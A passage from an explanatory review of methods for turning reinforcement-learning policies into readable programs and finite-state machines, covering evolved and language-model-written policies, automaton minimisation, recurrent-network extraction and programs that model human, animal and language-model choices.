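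On the easier track, 13 of 30 training runs produced a network that could finish a lap. These networks averaged 1:17, and roughly 70% to 75% of them also finished each of the two new tracks. On the harder track, only 4 of 15 runs succeeded, but all four networks finished both new tracks. Caution therefore explains much of the programs' advantage, although training cautious networks was unreliable.

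Rajabpour and colleagues also re-examined LEAPS, which searches for programs with high return without imitating a policy network. It first trains a neural network to convert programs into lists of numbers and back, placing programs with similar behaviour close together. It then searches these lists for one that decodes into a high-return program. Trivedi and colleagues introduced LEAPS in 2021 and tested it on five tasks in which a robot moves around a grid.

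The programs earned a perfect score on two of the five tasks, on the small grids used for the search and on 100×100 grids. Rajabpour and colleagues then trained a simple network whose inputs were the neighbouring cells, which were all the programs used, and its own last action. It earned a perfect score on four tasks at both sizes. Limiting the policy's inputs apparently mattered more than writing it as a program.

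### Describing only part of a policy

A policy may have no short description that covers everything it does, so AI-Interpret (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies*, 2021) looks for a simple rule that describes a large part of its behaviour. Its main application is to planning policies, which decide what information to look up before acting and when to stop looking. In a typical task, a person must choose a route through a network of locations and can first pay to reveal the reward at any of them.

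The method starts with demonstrations, which record what the policy inspected and when it stopped. It groups similar demonstrations and searches for a short logical formula, built from a list of meaningful conditions, that describes them. If no such formula performs well enough, the method leaves out groups that are hard to describe and tries again. The final formula must achieve a return close to the original policy's, so the method can't keep only a few easy demonstrations.

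Skirzyński and colleagues turned the rules into flowcharts and gave them to people. In three large experiments, each with a different kind of planning problem, the flowcharts significantly improved participants' planning and decisions. In a fourth, they trained people more effectively than performance feedback did. Because people had to use the rules, this is much better evidence of readability than a count of nodes or lines. The rules may still be incomplete descriptions of the policy, which may behave differently in the demonstrations that the method left out.

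### Explaining a maze agent with programs

Eberhardinger, Rupp and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Decision-Making Process in Reinforcement Learning with Genetic Programming*, evolved programs purely to imitate a trained agent. The agent walks through a maze, sees a 5×5 area and can turn left, turn right or move forward. The programs can check what is in a given cell and which way the agent is facing, and combine these tests with "if", "and", "or" and "not". The explanation for an action is the program together with the cells it checked.

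Their method cuts the agent's recorded behaviour into short sequences. A program gets credit for a sequence only if it reproduces every action in it. Fitness is

1 ÷ (1 + N − n + 0.025 × size)

where N is the number of sequences, n is the number the program reproduces, and size is the number of elements in the program. One more sequence is therefore worth 40 extra elements, which is a fairly weak incentive to keep programs short.

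Evolution starts with three-step sequences and moves to longer ones after ten generations, or earlier if it has imitated 95% of the data. At each stage, another program searches for code that successful programs share and adds it to the language as a new function. One such function checks for a wall directly ahead, and another turns left if a condition holds and moves forward otherwise. Together they give the rule "turn left if there is a wall ahead, otherwise go forward".

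Working up from three-step to nine-step sequences took about 14 minutes, compared with 208 minutes for the fastest alternative, a systematic search through possible programs. Genetic programming did worse than DreamCoder, which uses a neural network to direct such a search, on sequences of up to 35 steps, but genetic programming could imitate sequences twice as long as DreamCoder could.

The length of the action sequence matters because a wrong program can easily reproduce a few actions. With three actions to choose from, a program that chose at random would match a given three-step sequence once in 27 tries. About 37 in a population of 1,000 such programs would match it. For a given ten-step sequence, there is less than a 2% chance that even one would. Evolved programs don't choose at random, and a real maze has many straight corridors where "always go forward" is enough, so the true risk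 may be higher. Eberhardinger and colleagues warn that a program for a short sequence can point to cells that had nothing to do with the agent's decision. They describe extracting a program for the whole policy as future work.

### Language models as authors of policies

Several recent systems evolve policies written in an ordinary programming language. As in the EvoTrace runs, a language model writes the edits. These systems search for programs that earn a high return, without a trained policy to imitate. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on Lunar Lander with GPT-4o. They compared three ways of prompting the model and also trained a network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They counted a landing as successful if it earned at least 200 points.

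| Policy | Average reward | Successful landings | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO network | 214 | 60% | – |
| EvoEngineer, about 200 requests | 143.6 | 70% | 59 |
| EvoEngineer, about 45 requests | 66.6 | 40% | 30–50 |
| FunSearch, about 45 requests | 9.1 | 22% | 20–35 |
| EoH, about 45 requests | 6.2 | 16% | 25–40 |

EvoEngineer did best, probably because its prompts included statistics about the landings, descriptions of failures and hints about the task. FunSearch mainly showed the model a series of programs ordered from worse to better and asked it to continue the series.

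Guo and colleagues describe the 59-line program as more reliable on safety-critical measures, but the only such measure they report is the share of successful landings. They scored each program over ten episodes, and at that sample size the difference between 70% and 60% is one landing.

The average rewards also suggest that the program's failures were worse than the network's. If 70% of the program's landings earned at least 200 points, they contributed at least 140 points to its average of 143.6, so its failures averaged at most 12. If successful landings averaged 250 points for both policies, the network's failures would average 160 points and the program's about −105, which is more like a crash than a clumsy landing. Guo and colleagues say that evolved policies tend either to succeed decisively or to fail completely, which would be a serious drawback in a safety-critical system.

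In *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) also show the language model pictures of how each policy behaved. Their system, MLES, made 2,000 requests per run. On new Lunar Lander situations, its policies scored 0.82, compared with 0.85 for PPO and 0.78 for the same search without pictures. On new tracks in a car-racing game, they scored 96.4, compared with 94.5 for PPO and 79.3 without pictures, so showing the model the car's mistakes seems to have helped considerably.

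In games with opponents, a search has no fixed standard to aim for. *PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps a pool of its best programs, starting with one that acts at random. One language model writes a new program, and another analyzes its matches and suggests changes. The program joins the pool when it wins more than 60% of its matches against the programs already there.

Direct search can also find a policy that acts completely differently. Rajabpour and colleagues used FunSearch on a maze with few walls, where an agent must remember which cells it has visited. After 21 rounds, the language model had written breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that explores all cells one step away, then those two steps away, and so on. It solved every test on 20×20 and 100×100 grids, while a network with memory averaged about 0.1 out of 1. However, breadth-first search jumps between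 distant cells, which a walking agent cannot do. Rajabpour and colleagues acknowledge this and offer their single run as a proof of concept.

### Is the code short and readable?

MLES's best Lunar Lander program is mostly a retuned version of the hand-written rule the search started from, although it looks like a new strategy. In the table, x is the lander's horizontal position, and v and w are its horizontal and vertical speeds.

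| | Starting rule | Evolved rule |
|---|---|---|
| Target tilt | 0.5x + v | 0.5x + 0.5v |
| Largest target tilt | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Target height | 0.55 × size of x | 0.3 × size of x + 0.7w² |
| Tilt correction | 0.5 × tilt error − rotation speed | 1.6 × tilt error − 1.2 × rotation speed |
| A side engine may fire if the correction exceeds | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Taken together, the last two rows show that the evolved rule is less sensitive to rotation than the starting rule. If the lander isn't rotating, the correction reaches the threshold at almost the same tilt error under both rules, 0.1 under the starting rule and 0.094 under the evolved one. If the tilt is right but the lander is rotating, the rotation speed has to reach 0.05 under the starting rule and 0.125 under the evolved one.

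A comment beside the new threshold reads "Increased sensitivity for left engine". It may refer to an intermediate version of the program, but it would mislead a reader about how the final rule differs from the original. Hu and colleagues asked 20 graduate students with a computer science background to review the programs. The students reported that they understood the code and found the comments particularly helpful. These reports are weak evidence of readability, because readers can feel they understand a program without being able to predict what it will do.

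The car-racing program also contains surplus code. It works out which parts of the picture are grass and which are kerbs, then uses neither result. Another line adds 0.1 to the braking force, up to a maximum of 0.4, but the program resets the brake to zero at every step, so the result is always 0.1 and the maximum has no effect. The methods for simplifying evolved programs would remove all of this.

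For cart-pole, MLES started from a one-line rule that pushes right if 4 × the pole's angle + 2 × its rotation speed is above zero. The evolved program adds the cart's position and speed, the previous action, an extra multiplier for when the pole is falling away from upright, and special cases near the limits. Hu and colleagues describe the added complexity as an improvement. But Bastani and colleagues' decision tree, which checks only one condition, balanced the pole for all 200 steps of its version of the task.

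Such growth is not surprising, because MLES does not penalize length. Guo and colleagues say that their longer search made the code simpler, reducing it from 80 lines to 59, but their results table gives only 30 to 50 lines for the shorter search. Anyone can inspect a 59-line program, which is an advantage over a network with about 10,000 weights, but the program is still much more complex than a formula such as "push in the direction the car is moving".

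## Extracting a finite-state machine from a policy with memory

A policy with memory can take different actions on the same observation, which a decision tree or formula that uses only the current observation cannot reproduce. Suppose the forager rests in hiding for three steps after it sees a predator. The predator may leave before those steps are over, and the forager's energy and distance from food may then be the same as at an ordinary moment when it would move. A tree over energy and distance must give the same action in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong however many leaves it has.

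Adding the last three observations to the tree's inputs would solve this problem, but a fixed number of past observations is not always enough. If seeing a predator once makes the forager cautious for the rest of its life, that sighting could be any number of steps in the past. A finite-state machine can still describe this policy, because it only has to store whether the forager has seen a predator.

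### States, actions and transitions

A finite-state machine with an action attached to each state, which computer scientists call a Moore machine, has three parts:

- a finite list of states, one of which is the starting state
- an action for each state
- a table that gives the next state for every combination of state and observation.

The agent's only memory is its current state. At each step, it takes the action assigned to that state, makes an observation and looks up the next state.

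Researchers often evolve such machines to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In every round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns a player more in that round whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate (usually 3 points each) than if they both defect (1 point each). Suppose evolution has produced this player, which observes its opponent's last move:

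| State | Action | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | Cooperate | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | Defect | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | Cooperate | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | Defect | 3 | 2 |

Play can move from state 1 to states 2 and 3, and from either of those to state 4, so the player can reach all four states. Some of them may still be duplicates. The standard way to find out is partition refinement, which Murase and Baek (2019), in *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas*, apply to strategies for games like this one:

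1. Put all states with the same action in one group. Here the groups are {1, 3} and {2, 4}.
2. For each state, note which group it moves to after each observation. If two states in a group differ, split the group.
3. Repeat step 2 until no group splits, then merge each group into a single state.

After the opponent cooperates, states 1 and 3 move to each other, so both stay in the cooperating group. After a defection, they move to states 2 and 4, which are both in the defecting group. States 2 and 4 move to states 1 and 3 after the opponent cooperates, and to each other after a defection. Neither group splits, which leaves two states:

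| State | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (start) | Cooperate | Defect |
| Defect | Cooperate | Defect |

The player's next action always matches the opponent's last move, so the rule is "cooperate first, then copy the opponent", a strategy called tit-for-tat.

Merging the states in each final group does not change how the machine plays against any opponent, because those states all give the same action and any given observation takes them all to the same group. Any two states in different groups respond differently to at least one sequence of opponent moves, so no smaller machine has the same behaviour. The procedure always finds this smallest machine, whereas no procedure can always find the smallest equivalent of a program with loops.

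A small change can remove all the duplicates. Suppose a mutation sends state 3 to state 1 after a defection, instead of to state 4. The player now forgives a defection in state 3 but not in state 1, so those states are no longer equivalent. States 2 and 4 then differ too, because state 2 leads to state 1 when the opponent cooperates and state 4 leads to state 3, so the mutated player needs all four states.

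A decision tree over the opponent's last move could express all of tit-for-tat except its opening move, but other strategies need a finite-state machine. Murase and Baek give the example of contrite tit-for-tat, in which each player has a good or bad standing that depends on earlier moves. A machine for this strategy needs only four states, but no fixed number of past rounds is enough to describe it.

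### Surplus states in evolved players

Evolved machines often contain states that they can never enter. Vincent and Fryer (2021), in *Top Score in Axelrod Tournament*, started from a hand-written machine and evolved it to compete against more than 200 strategies in the Axelrod library, a public collection for the prisoner's dilemma. The final machine had eight states and came first. To find the useful ones, they followed the transitions from the start:

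- State 5, the starting state, leads to itself or state 7.
- State 7 leads to state 4 or 6.
- State 4 leads back to state 5 or 7.
- State 6 leads to state 3 or 8.
- State 3 leads to itself or state 8.
- State 8 leads to state 3 or 4.

Vincent and Fryer deleted states 1 and 2, which the machine can never reach. The six-state machine also came first, with a median score of 2.878 per round, compared with 2.888 for the eight-state version. Deleting unreachable states cannot change the machine's moves, so the difference presumably comes from chance in the tournaments. This difference is about five times the six-state machine's lead over the runner-up, so its first place is less secure than it looks from the ranking.

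A machine's play can also improve as its number of usable states falls. In generation 351, the number of states the evolving machine could reach fell from seven to six, and its average score rose from 2.872 to 2.886. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) likewise reports two unused states among the 16 in its trained machines.

Vincent and Fryer removed only unreachable states, so their machine may have duplicate states too. States 4 and 5 lead to the same two states, as do states 3 and 6. Whether either pair can merge depends on the actions the states take and on which state each of the opponent's moves leads to.

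Murase and Baek show that strategies written as tables with one entry for every recent history can contain a lot of duplication. Their strategies did not come from an evolutionary run, but the merging works the same way. Merging reduced tit-for-tat from 4 histories to 2 states, and a strategy that uses the last two rounds from 16 to 4. For a three-player game, it reduced one table from 64 entries to 6 states and another from 512 entries to 10. The states of the smaller machines often had a clear meaning, such as full trust in both other players or distrust of one of them.

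This simplification loses information that matters if players sometimes make the wrong move by mistake. The 16-entry strategy normally plays tit-for-tat, but if it defects by accident, it switches to a repair routine that accepts the opponent's punishment and restores cooperation. Murase and Baek's four-state machine leaves out transitions caused by the player's own errors, and two of its states have to split if those transitions are included. If unreachable states were also removed, only plain tit-for-tat would remain, because a player that starts from mutual cooperation and never makes a mistake never enters the repair routine.

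Penalising a machine's size during evolution can change the behaviour that evolves. In *finite automata play repeated prisoners dilemma with information*, cooperation emerged from a hostile starting population but broke down when larger machines were penalised. A penalty for switching states often did not disrupt cooperation. *Coevolution of Finite Automata with Errors* found that machines became less complex and less cooperative as errors became more common. The size of a small evolved machine may therefore reflect the conditions under which it evolved as well as the game.

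### Turning a recurrent network into a machine

A recurrent network has a hidden state too, but it is a list of continuously varying numbers, and the network rarely returns to exactly the same list. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, replace these numbers with discrete codes:

1. Run the trained network and record its hidden state at every step, along with the features it extracts from the observation. For Atari games, some random actions add variety to the recordings.
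2. Train two additional networks, one on the hidden states and one on the features. Each compresses its input into a code and then reconstructs the input from that code. Every element of the code must be −1, 0 or 1.
3. Insert both into the original network, so that its memory and its observations pass through the codes at every step.
4. If the score drops, fine-tune the combined network to match the original's action probabilities.
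5. Run the combined network and record each transition: the old memory code, the observation code, the new memory code and the action. Every distinct memory code becomes a state, and every distinct observation code becomes an observation symbol.
6. Minimise the machine, and merge observation symbols that always have the same effect.

A code with 64 elements has about 3.4×10³⁰ possible values, but no finite-state machine extracted from an Atari policy in the study had more than 2,621 states, even before minimisation.

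Koul and colleagues first tried the method on tasks for which they knew the right answer. One task required only the current observation, another only counting time steps, and a third both. They tried each of these three with four combinations of code lengths, and 11 of the 12 machines were the smallest possible. The exception was right 98% of the time and had 50 states instead of 10. In another task, a network had to recognise strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, which takes four states. With an 8-element code, the machine was 96% accurate and had 115 states. With a 16-element code, it was perfect and had four. A large machine can therefore result from poor compression rather than a complicated policy.

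For six Atari games, nobody knew the right answer in advance. The ranges in the table cover four combinations of code lengths.

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before minimising | States after | Observation symbols after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
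| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

The machines for Freeway and Bowling have a single observation symbol, so nothing on the screen can affect their actions. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and the machine always moves up. A DQN scored 30.3, while the network and its machine both scored 21, so reacting to the traffic probably helps. In Bowling, the machine plays an opening sequence and then repeats a loop of actions. Koul and colleagues point out that this is hard to notice by watching the game.

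The Bowling machines all score 60 but may not all play the same way. A machine with one observation symbol always produces the same sequence of actions, and each sequence has only one minimal machine. If the 24-state and 33-state versions are both minimal, they produce different sequences, so at least one of them plays differently from the network they both came from.

In Breakout, the player must press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board. The original network does this, but the machine waits until time runs out. Koul and colleagues trace the losses in Breakout and Space Invaders to situations like this one, which occurred too rarely for the compression networks to reconstruct well.

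### What minimisation can hide

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, object that the smallest machine is often a poor explanation. Minimisation merges states whenever the logic allows it, even if they mean different things to a person. In Pong and Bowling, Danesh and colleagues found single states that the machine entered from four scenes with nothing obvious in common.

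They therefore start from the full machine and shorten only its diagram:

- A chain of states that always follow one another becomes one arrow, labelled with the number of steps.
- Loops that the agent goes round only once become part of the chain.
- Several observations that lead from one state to the same next state share an arrow.
- Periods at the beginning and end of a game when actions have no effect also become a single arrow. A person has to mark these.

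None of this changes the policy. The remaining states are decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. For each one, Danesh and colleagues compare two observations that lead to different next states and calculate which parts of the image account for the difference.

They then test whether the choice of branch affects the score. Starting with the least used branch, they remove one branch at a time, send the agent down the most common branch instead, and rerun the game. If the score doesn't drop, they leave the branch out. This step can change what the agent does, so it tests only whether the policy needs the observation to earn its score.

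The table gives the results for the smaller of the two code lengths they tried on each task.

| Task | States in full machine | Decision points | Decision points after pruning | Score before and after pruning | States in smallest machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 383 | 0 | 0 | 21, 21 | 3 |
| Bowling | 608 | 5 | 0 | 60, 60 | 5 |
| Boxing | 1,274 | 0 | 0 | 100, 100 | 19 |
| Breakout | 2,479 | 4 | 0 | 404, 404 | 8 |
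| Ms. Pac-Man | 728 | 43 | 0 | 3,060, 3,060 | 21 |
| Seaquest | 2,167 | 46 | 0 | 2,580, 2,580 | 16 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 | 0 | 1,820, 1,820 | 30 |
| Cart-pole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 500, 500 | 3 |
| Acrobot | 12 | 9 | 2 | −77.1, −80.7 | 3 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,426 | 195 | 184 | 180.4, 172.2 | 41 |

None of the seven Atari policies needed observations. With the longer codes, the Pong machine had one important decision point, at the start of each round, where it chose between loops of actions. The two scenes that led to different loops were almost identical, but the ball's starting position differs very slightly between odd and even rounds, and the network had learned a separate routine for each. One routine was enough to win every point. Policies from a stronger learning algorithm gave the same result, although they scored about 10,000 on Ms. Pac-Man and more than 380,000 on Seaquest.

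These games were deterministic, so a fixed sequence of actions can always reproduce a good game, as Danesh and colleagues acknowledge. They were surprised that the networks had learned so little else. In the control tasks, which start from random positions, observations did matter. The pruned cart-pole machine mostly alternates between a state that pushes left and one that pushes right, and it switches to pushing right when the pole's velocity passes a clear threshold. The Lunar Lander machine kept almost all its decision points. In Atari games with added randomness, the machines consisted mostly of long sequences that different episodes hardly shared, and the method did not produce a readable result.

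Minimisation can also make a policy look more responsive than the recordings justify. In Boxing, none of the 1,274 states in the full machine was a decision point, but all 19 states in the smallest machine were. Suppose the agent visited state A only with observation 1 and state B only with observation 2, so that each state has one exit. If the two states merge, the new state has two exits, and the agent appears to choose between them based on what is on the screen.

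Such merges are possible because recordings fill in only a small part of the transition table. The minimisation method in both studies can treat a gap in the table as whatever allows two states to merge. The smallest machine then matches the recordings but may behave differently in a new episode. This would explain why, on Lunar Lander, the full machine with longer codes scored 204.9 and the supposedly equivalent smallest one scored 147. Partition refinement on the prisoner's dilemma player avoids this problem because that player's table is complete.

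The gaps also cast doubt on conclusions about memory drawn from the Pong machine. In Koul and colleagues' smallest machine, each observation leads to the same state whatever came before, so they concluded that the policy needs no memory. Danesh and colleagues concluded that a similar policy needs no observations. In a deterministic game where nearly every step has its own screen, the recordings fit both descriptions, because the screen and the time step can be inferred from each other. Moving the ball unexpectedly would help distinguish them, because a policy that reacts to the screen should adjust, while a fixed sequence of actions would continue unchanged.

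### Newer extraction methods

Rounding each element of a code separately creates far more possible states than a policy needs. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar criticism of other methods that divide up the hidden state, because the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by fixing the number of memory states in advance. They train a second network to imitate the first, but let it remember only which of, say, three states it is in. They then feed the second network every combination of state and observation to fill in the whole table.

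Hudák and colleagues compared this with Alergia, an older algorithm that needs only recorded behaviour. Alergia arranges the recorded histories as a tree in which histories with the same beginning share a path. It then merges two points in the tree if a statistical test finds no difference in what the policy did afterwards. Both methods produce a machine whose action depends on the current observation as well as its state, and which can choose actions and next states at random.

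On seven tasks with up to 520,000 situations, machines with three memory states performed almost as well as the original networks. In a maze, the network scored 8.86 and the three-state machine 8.54, while a machine built with Alergia needed 20 states to score 8.52. In a task called Evade, the network succeeded 85% of the time and the three-state machine 84%. A model checker can calculate the machine's value exactly, but Hudák and colleagues had to estimate the network's value from simulations.

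A machine with only three memory states can still be a long rule. Evade has about 158,000 possible observations, so a full table for three states has about 474,000 entries, compared with 66 for the maze. Limiting memory can also reduce performance. When one policy had to work in thousands of versions of an obstacle-avoidance task, the machine fell further behind as the network improved. The same imitation network kept up without the limit, so the shortage of memory states caused the gap.

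Transformers, the networks behind most language models, do not carry a hidden state from step to step in the same way. *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes how Zhang and colleagues (2024) treat a transformer as a black box, approximate its state changes as it generates text, and convert the result into a finite-state machine. They studied text generation, not agents that act for reward.

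The strongest guarantees come from small recurrent controllers that learn exact procedures. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) trained controllers to add, multiply and run simple programs by moving around a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The controllers learned by imitating an expert's visible actions, not from rewards. To extract a machine, Papazov and colleagues group hidden states that lie within a distance ε of each other and record which group follows which. They merge groups until each symbol leads from a group to only one next group. If this produces a contradiction, they halve ε and start again. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same basic idea, assigning two input sequences to one state if the network can no longer distinguish them.

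Some of the addition controllers saw numbers of at most three digits in training and correctly added numbers of 5,000 digits, but tests alone would not have established that they had learned the right procedure. Papazov and colleagues built a 14-state machine for binary addition that matches the 11-state expert on every input of the training lengths but stops too early on longer ones. They also prove that no algorithm can calculate, for any two such machines, an input length up to which testing would be enough.

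The researchers therefore proved the extracted machines correct. GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, and the researchers checked them. The proofs match each state of the machine to a stage of the expert's procedure and show that every transition preserves the match, so they cover inputs of any length. The guarantee extends to the networks themselves only on the assumption that further runs would never add a new state or transition. In one example, the extracted machine stopped changing after 23 runs, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

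## Inferring the rule from behaviour alone

Extracting a finite-state machine from a network usually requires access to its hidden states, or at least the ability to run it in any situation. Researchers have neither when they study people and animals. Anyone can send new prompts to a closed language model such as Gemini, but its developer keeps the weights private. In these cases, researchers work from a record of what the agent observed, what it chose and what reward it received.

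### From a record of choices to a program

Suppose the forager visits patch A or patch B every day, and the only evidence is a list of its visits and meals. A candidate program might keep an estimate V of the food in each patch. After each visit, it updates the estimate for that patch, where r is the amount eaten:

V ← V + α(r − V)

It then predicts the next visit:

probability of A = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β(V(A) − V(B))))

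The parameter α sets how quickly new meals change the forager's estimates, and β sets how strongly the forager favours the better patch. An optimiser finds the values of α and β that give the recorded choices the highest probability.

The usual score is the normalised likelihood, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the program gave to the agent's choices. If those probabilities are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4, their product is 0.16 and the score is its cube root, 0.54. Guessing between two patches scores 0.5. No program will score 1 on an agent that chooses partly at random, so researchers also train a large neural network on the same record and use its score as a rough guide to how much of the behaviour is predictable.

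Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, automated the search for such programs with FunSearch, which uses a language model to write candidate programs. An optimiser fits each program's parameters to part of the record, and the system scores the program on the rest.

The records came from three species performing a classic reward-learning task. For each species, the best programs predicted choices better than the leading hand-written model. Castro and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses about how people and animals decide.

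### Measuring simplicity with Halstead effort

A search that rewards only prediction tends to produce long programs, so later studies also reward simplicity. They measure it by Halstead effort, a software engineering formula that estimates how hard a program is to write or understand. It counts operators, such as + and IFGT, and operands, which are the things they act on:

volume = (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(n₁ + n₂)

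difficulty = (n₁ ÷ 2) × (N₂ ÷ n₂)

effort = difficulty × volume

N₁ and N₂ are the total numbers of operators and operands, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of distinct ones. The table applies the formula to the forager's evolved rule before and after simplification.

| | Long rule | Short rule |
|---|---|---|
| Operators, total (different) | 9 (5) | 2 (2) |
| Operands, total (different) | 14 (4) | 5 (4) |
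| Volume | 72.9 | 18.1 |
| Difficulty | 8.75 | 1.25 |
| Effort | 638 | 23 |

The long rule has about three times as many nodes but 28 times the effort, because it is longer, uses more kinds of operator and repeats the same operands. Neither the formula nor a node count accounts for layout or whether the names mean anything to a reader.

### Fitting first, simplifying afterwards

Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, used AlphaEvolve, a more recent system of the same kind as FunSearch, to search in two stages. They first searched only for programs that predicted well, then for the simplest program that scored above a set minimum. They ran the second stage with a high, a medium and a low minimum. The data came from five experiments in which people, rats, flies or monkeys chose repeatedly between options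 with changing rewards.

The best-fitting programs predicted choices about as well as neural networks, but averaged 12.7 times the Halstead effort of the hand-written models. Simplification cut this effort to 30% with the high floor, 14% with the medium floor and 10% with the low floor. The low-floor programs were simpler than the hand-written models, and nearly all the evolved programs still predicted better. Kasenberg and colleagues found the low-floor programs easy to follow, but often could not fully understand the high-floor ones.

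For people choosing among four options, the programs seemed to adjust the value of the chosen option gradually, as the forager's update does. When the researchers tested which parts mattered, they found that a simpler rule was enough. The latest reward completely replaces the chosen option's old value, as in the forager's update with α = 1. The values of the other three options drift towards the average of recent rewards.

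This rule predicts that a high reward on the latest choice should encourage a person to repeat it, but earlier high rewards should encourage switching, because they raise the values of the other options and no longer count for the chosen one. Kasenberg and colleagues found this pattern in the same dataset they had used to produce the programs, so new data would be stronger support. Even so, the search was not designed to find this pattern, and standard learning rules predict the opposite.

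### People and language models at rock-paper-scissors

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, applied the approach to people and language models. The human data, which Brockbank and Vul published in 2024, contain 129,087 choices by 411 people playing rock-paper-scissors against simple bots. Each game lasted 300 rounds, with 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss.

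Seven of the 15 bots follow a fixed pattern 90% of the time, such as playing whatever beats their own last move. The other eight look for patterns in the player's moves and play whatever beats the move they predict. A player can exploit any of the bots by working out its pattern.

Wang and colleagues had four language models play 20 games against each bot, which gave 90,000 choices per model. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B, an open-weight model. The first three won more often than people and found the bots' patterns sooner. GPT OSS 120B won less often as games went on. No player did much better than chance against the hardest fixed-pattern bot.

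Part of the language models' advantage may come from differences in the test conditions. People saw the result of each round and had to remember the earlier ones, while the models received the full list of moves before every choice, along with an instruction to "consider the opponent's strategy".

For each type of player, AlphaEvolve searched for programs that predict the next move from the latest moves, the reward and an internal memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the programs, which could have at most ten parameters. Half the games guided the search, and the other half tested the results. Wang and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all the people together, because most had played only one game. They compared the programs with three baselines:

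- random play, the best strategy against a perfect opponent, which scores exactly 1/3
- a standard learning model from behavioural game theory, extended to keep separate estimates for each of the 81 possible histories of the last two rounds
- a recurrent neural network.

The evolved programs predicted all five types of player significantly better than the game-theory model did. They predicted people and GPT OSS 120B about as well as the neural network did, and predicted the other three models better than it did.

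Many programs of very different complexity scored almost equally well. Wang and colleagues therefore took the programs with the best trade-offs between fit and simplicity, kept those within 0.005 of the highest score, and chose the one with the least Halstead effort. The program chosen for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491. It scored 0.462 on new games with all the payoffs multiplied by 10, so its form still worked fairly well.

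### What the recovered programs contain

All five programs learn a value for each move and model the opponent. In four of them, the values depend on both players' moves in the previous round, which takes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 numbers.

| | People | GPT OSS 120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the table of values | 27 | 3 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Numbers in the opponent model | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 27 |
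| Also updates the values of moves not played | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The opponent model in the human program records how often the opponent has recently played rock, paper and scissors. The opponent model in the Gemini 2.5 Pro program records how often each move has followed each other move, and the one in the GPT 5.1 program uses the opponent's last two moves. Wang and colleagues suggest that these richer opponent models explain why the stronger language models win more often than people.

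Suppose a win scores 3 points, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and a bot nearly always plays rock, paper and scissors in a repeating cycle. It plays each move a third of the time, so a player who knows only these overall frequencies expects 0.67 points from any reply. A table of which move follows which soon shows that paper follows rock about 90% of the time. If rock and scissors each follow rock 5% of the time, then after the bot plays rock, the expected payoff is 2.65 points for scissors, 0.10 for paper and −0.75 for rock.

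People do beat this bot well above chance, though, and the human program reproduces their success against the fixed-pattern bots. Its code suggests how. The three numbers f follow the rule

f ← (1 − λ)f + λx

where x marks the opponent's latest move. With a small λ, f holds long-run frequencies. With λ = 1, it holds only the latest move. The program uses f to look up entries in its table of values, so with a large λ it can learn from rewards which reply works after each of the opponent's moves. The size of the opponent model therefore does not show that people ignore sequences. They may learn "scissors works after rock" without predicting that paper comes next.

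Names in the code need similar care. The human program has a parameter called "stickiness bias", but its fitted value can be negative, which would make the program avoid repeating its last move.

The selection rule also limits what the comparison can show. If a nine-number opponent model improved predictions of people's moves by only 0.004, the rule would select a simpler program without it. Still, a further test supports a real difference between people and the language models. When Wang and colleagues refitted each program's parameters to every other type of player, the human program predicted the language models significantly worse than their own programs did, and the language models' programs predicted people worse than the human program did. The programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 were nearly interchangeable.

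Wang and colleagues stress that the programs are hypotheses supported by their predictions, not proven accounts of how people decide. The programs also describe an average player. If half the people always repeated a winning move and the other half never did, a single program might predict a 50% chance of repeating it, even though no individual behaves that way.

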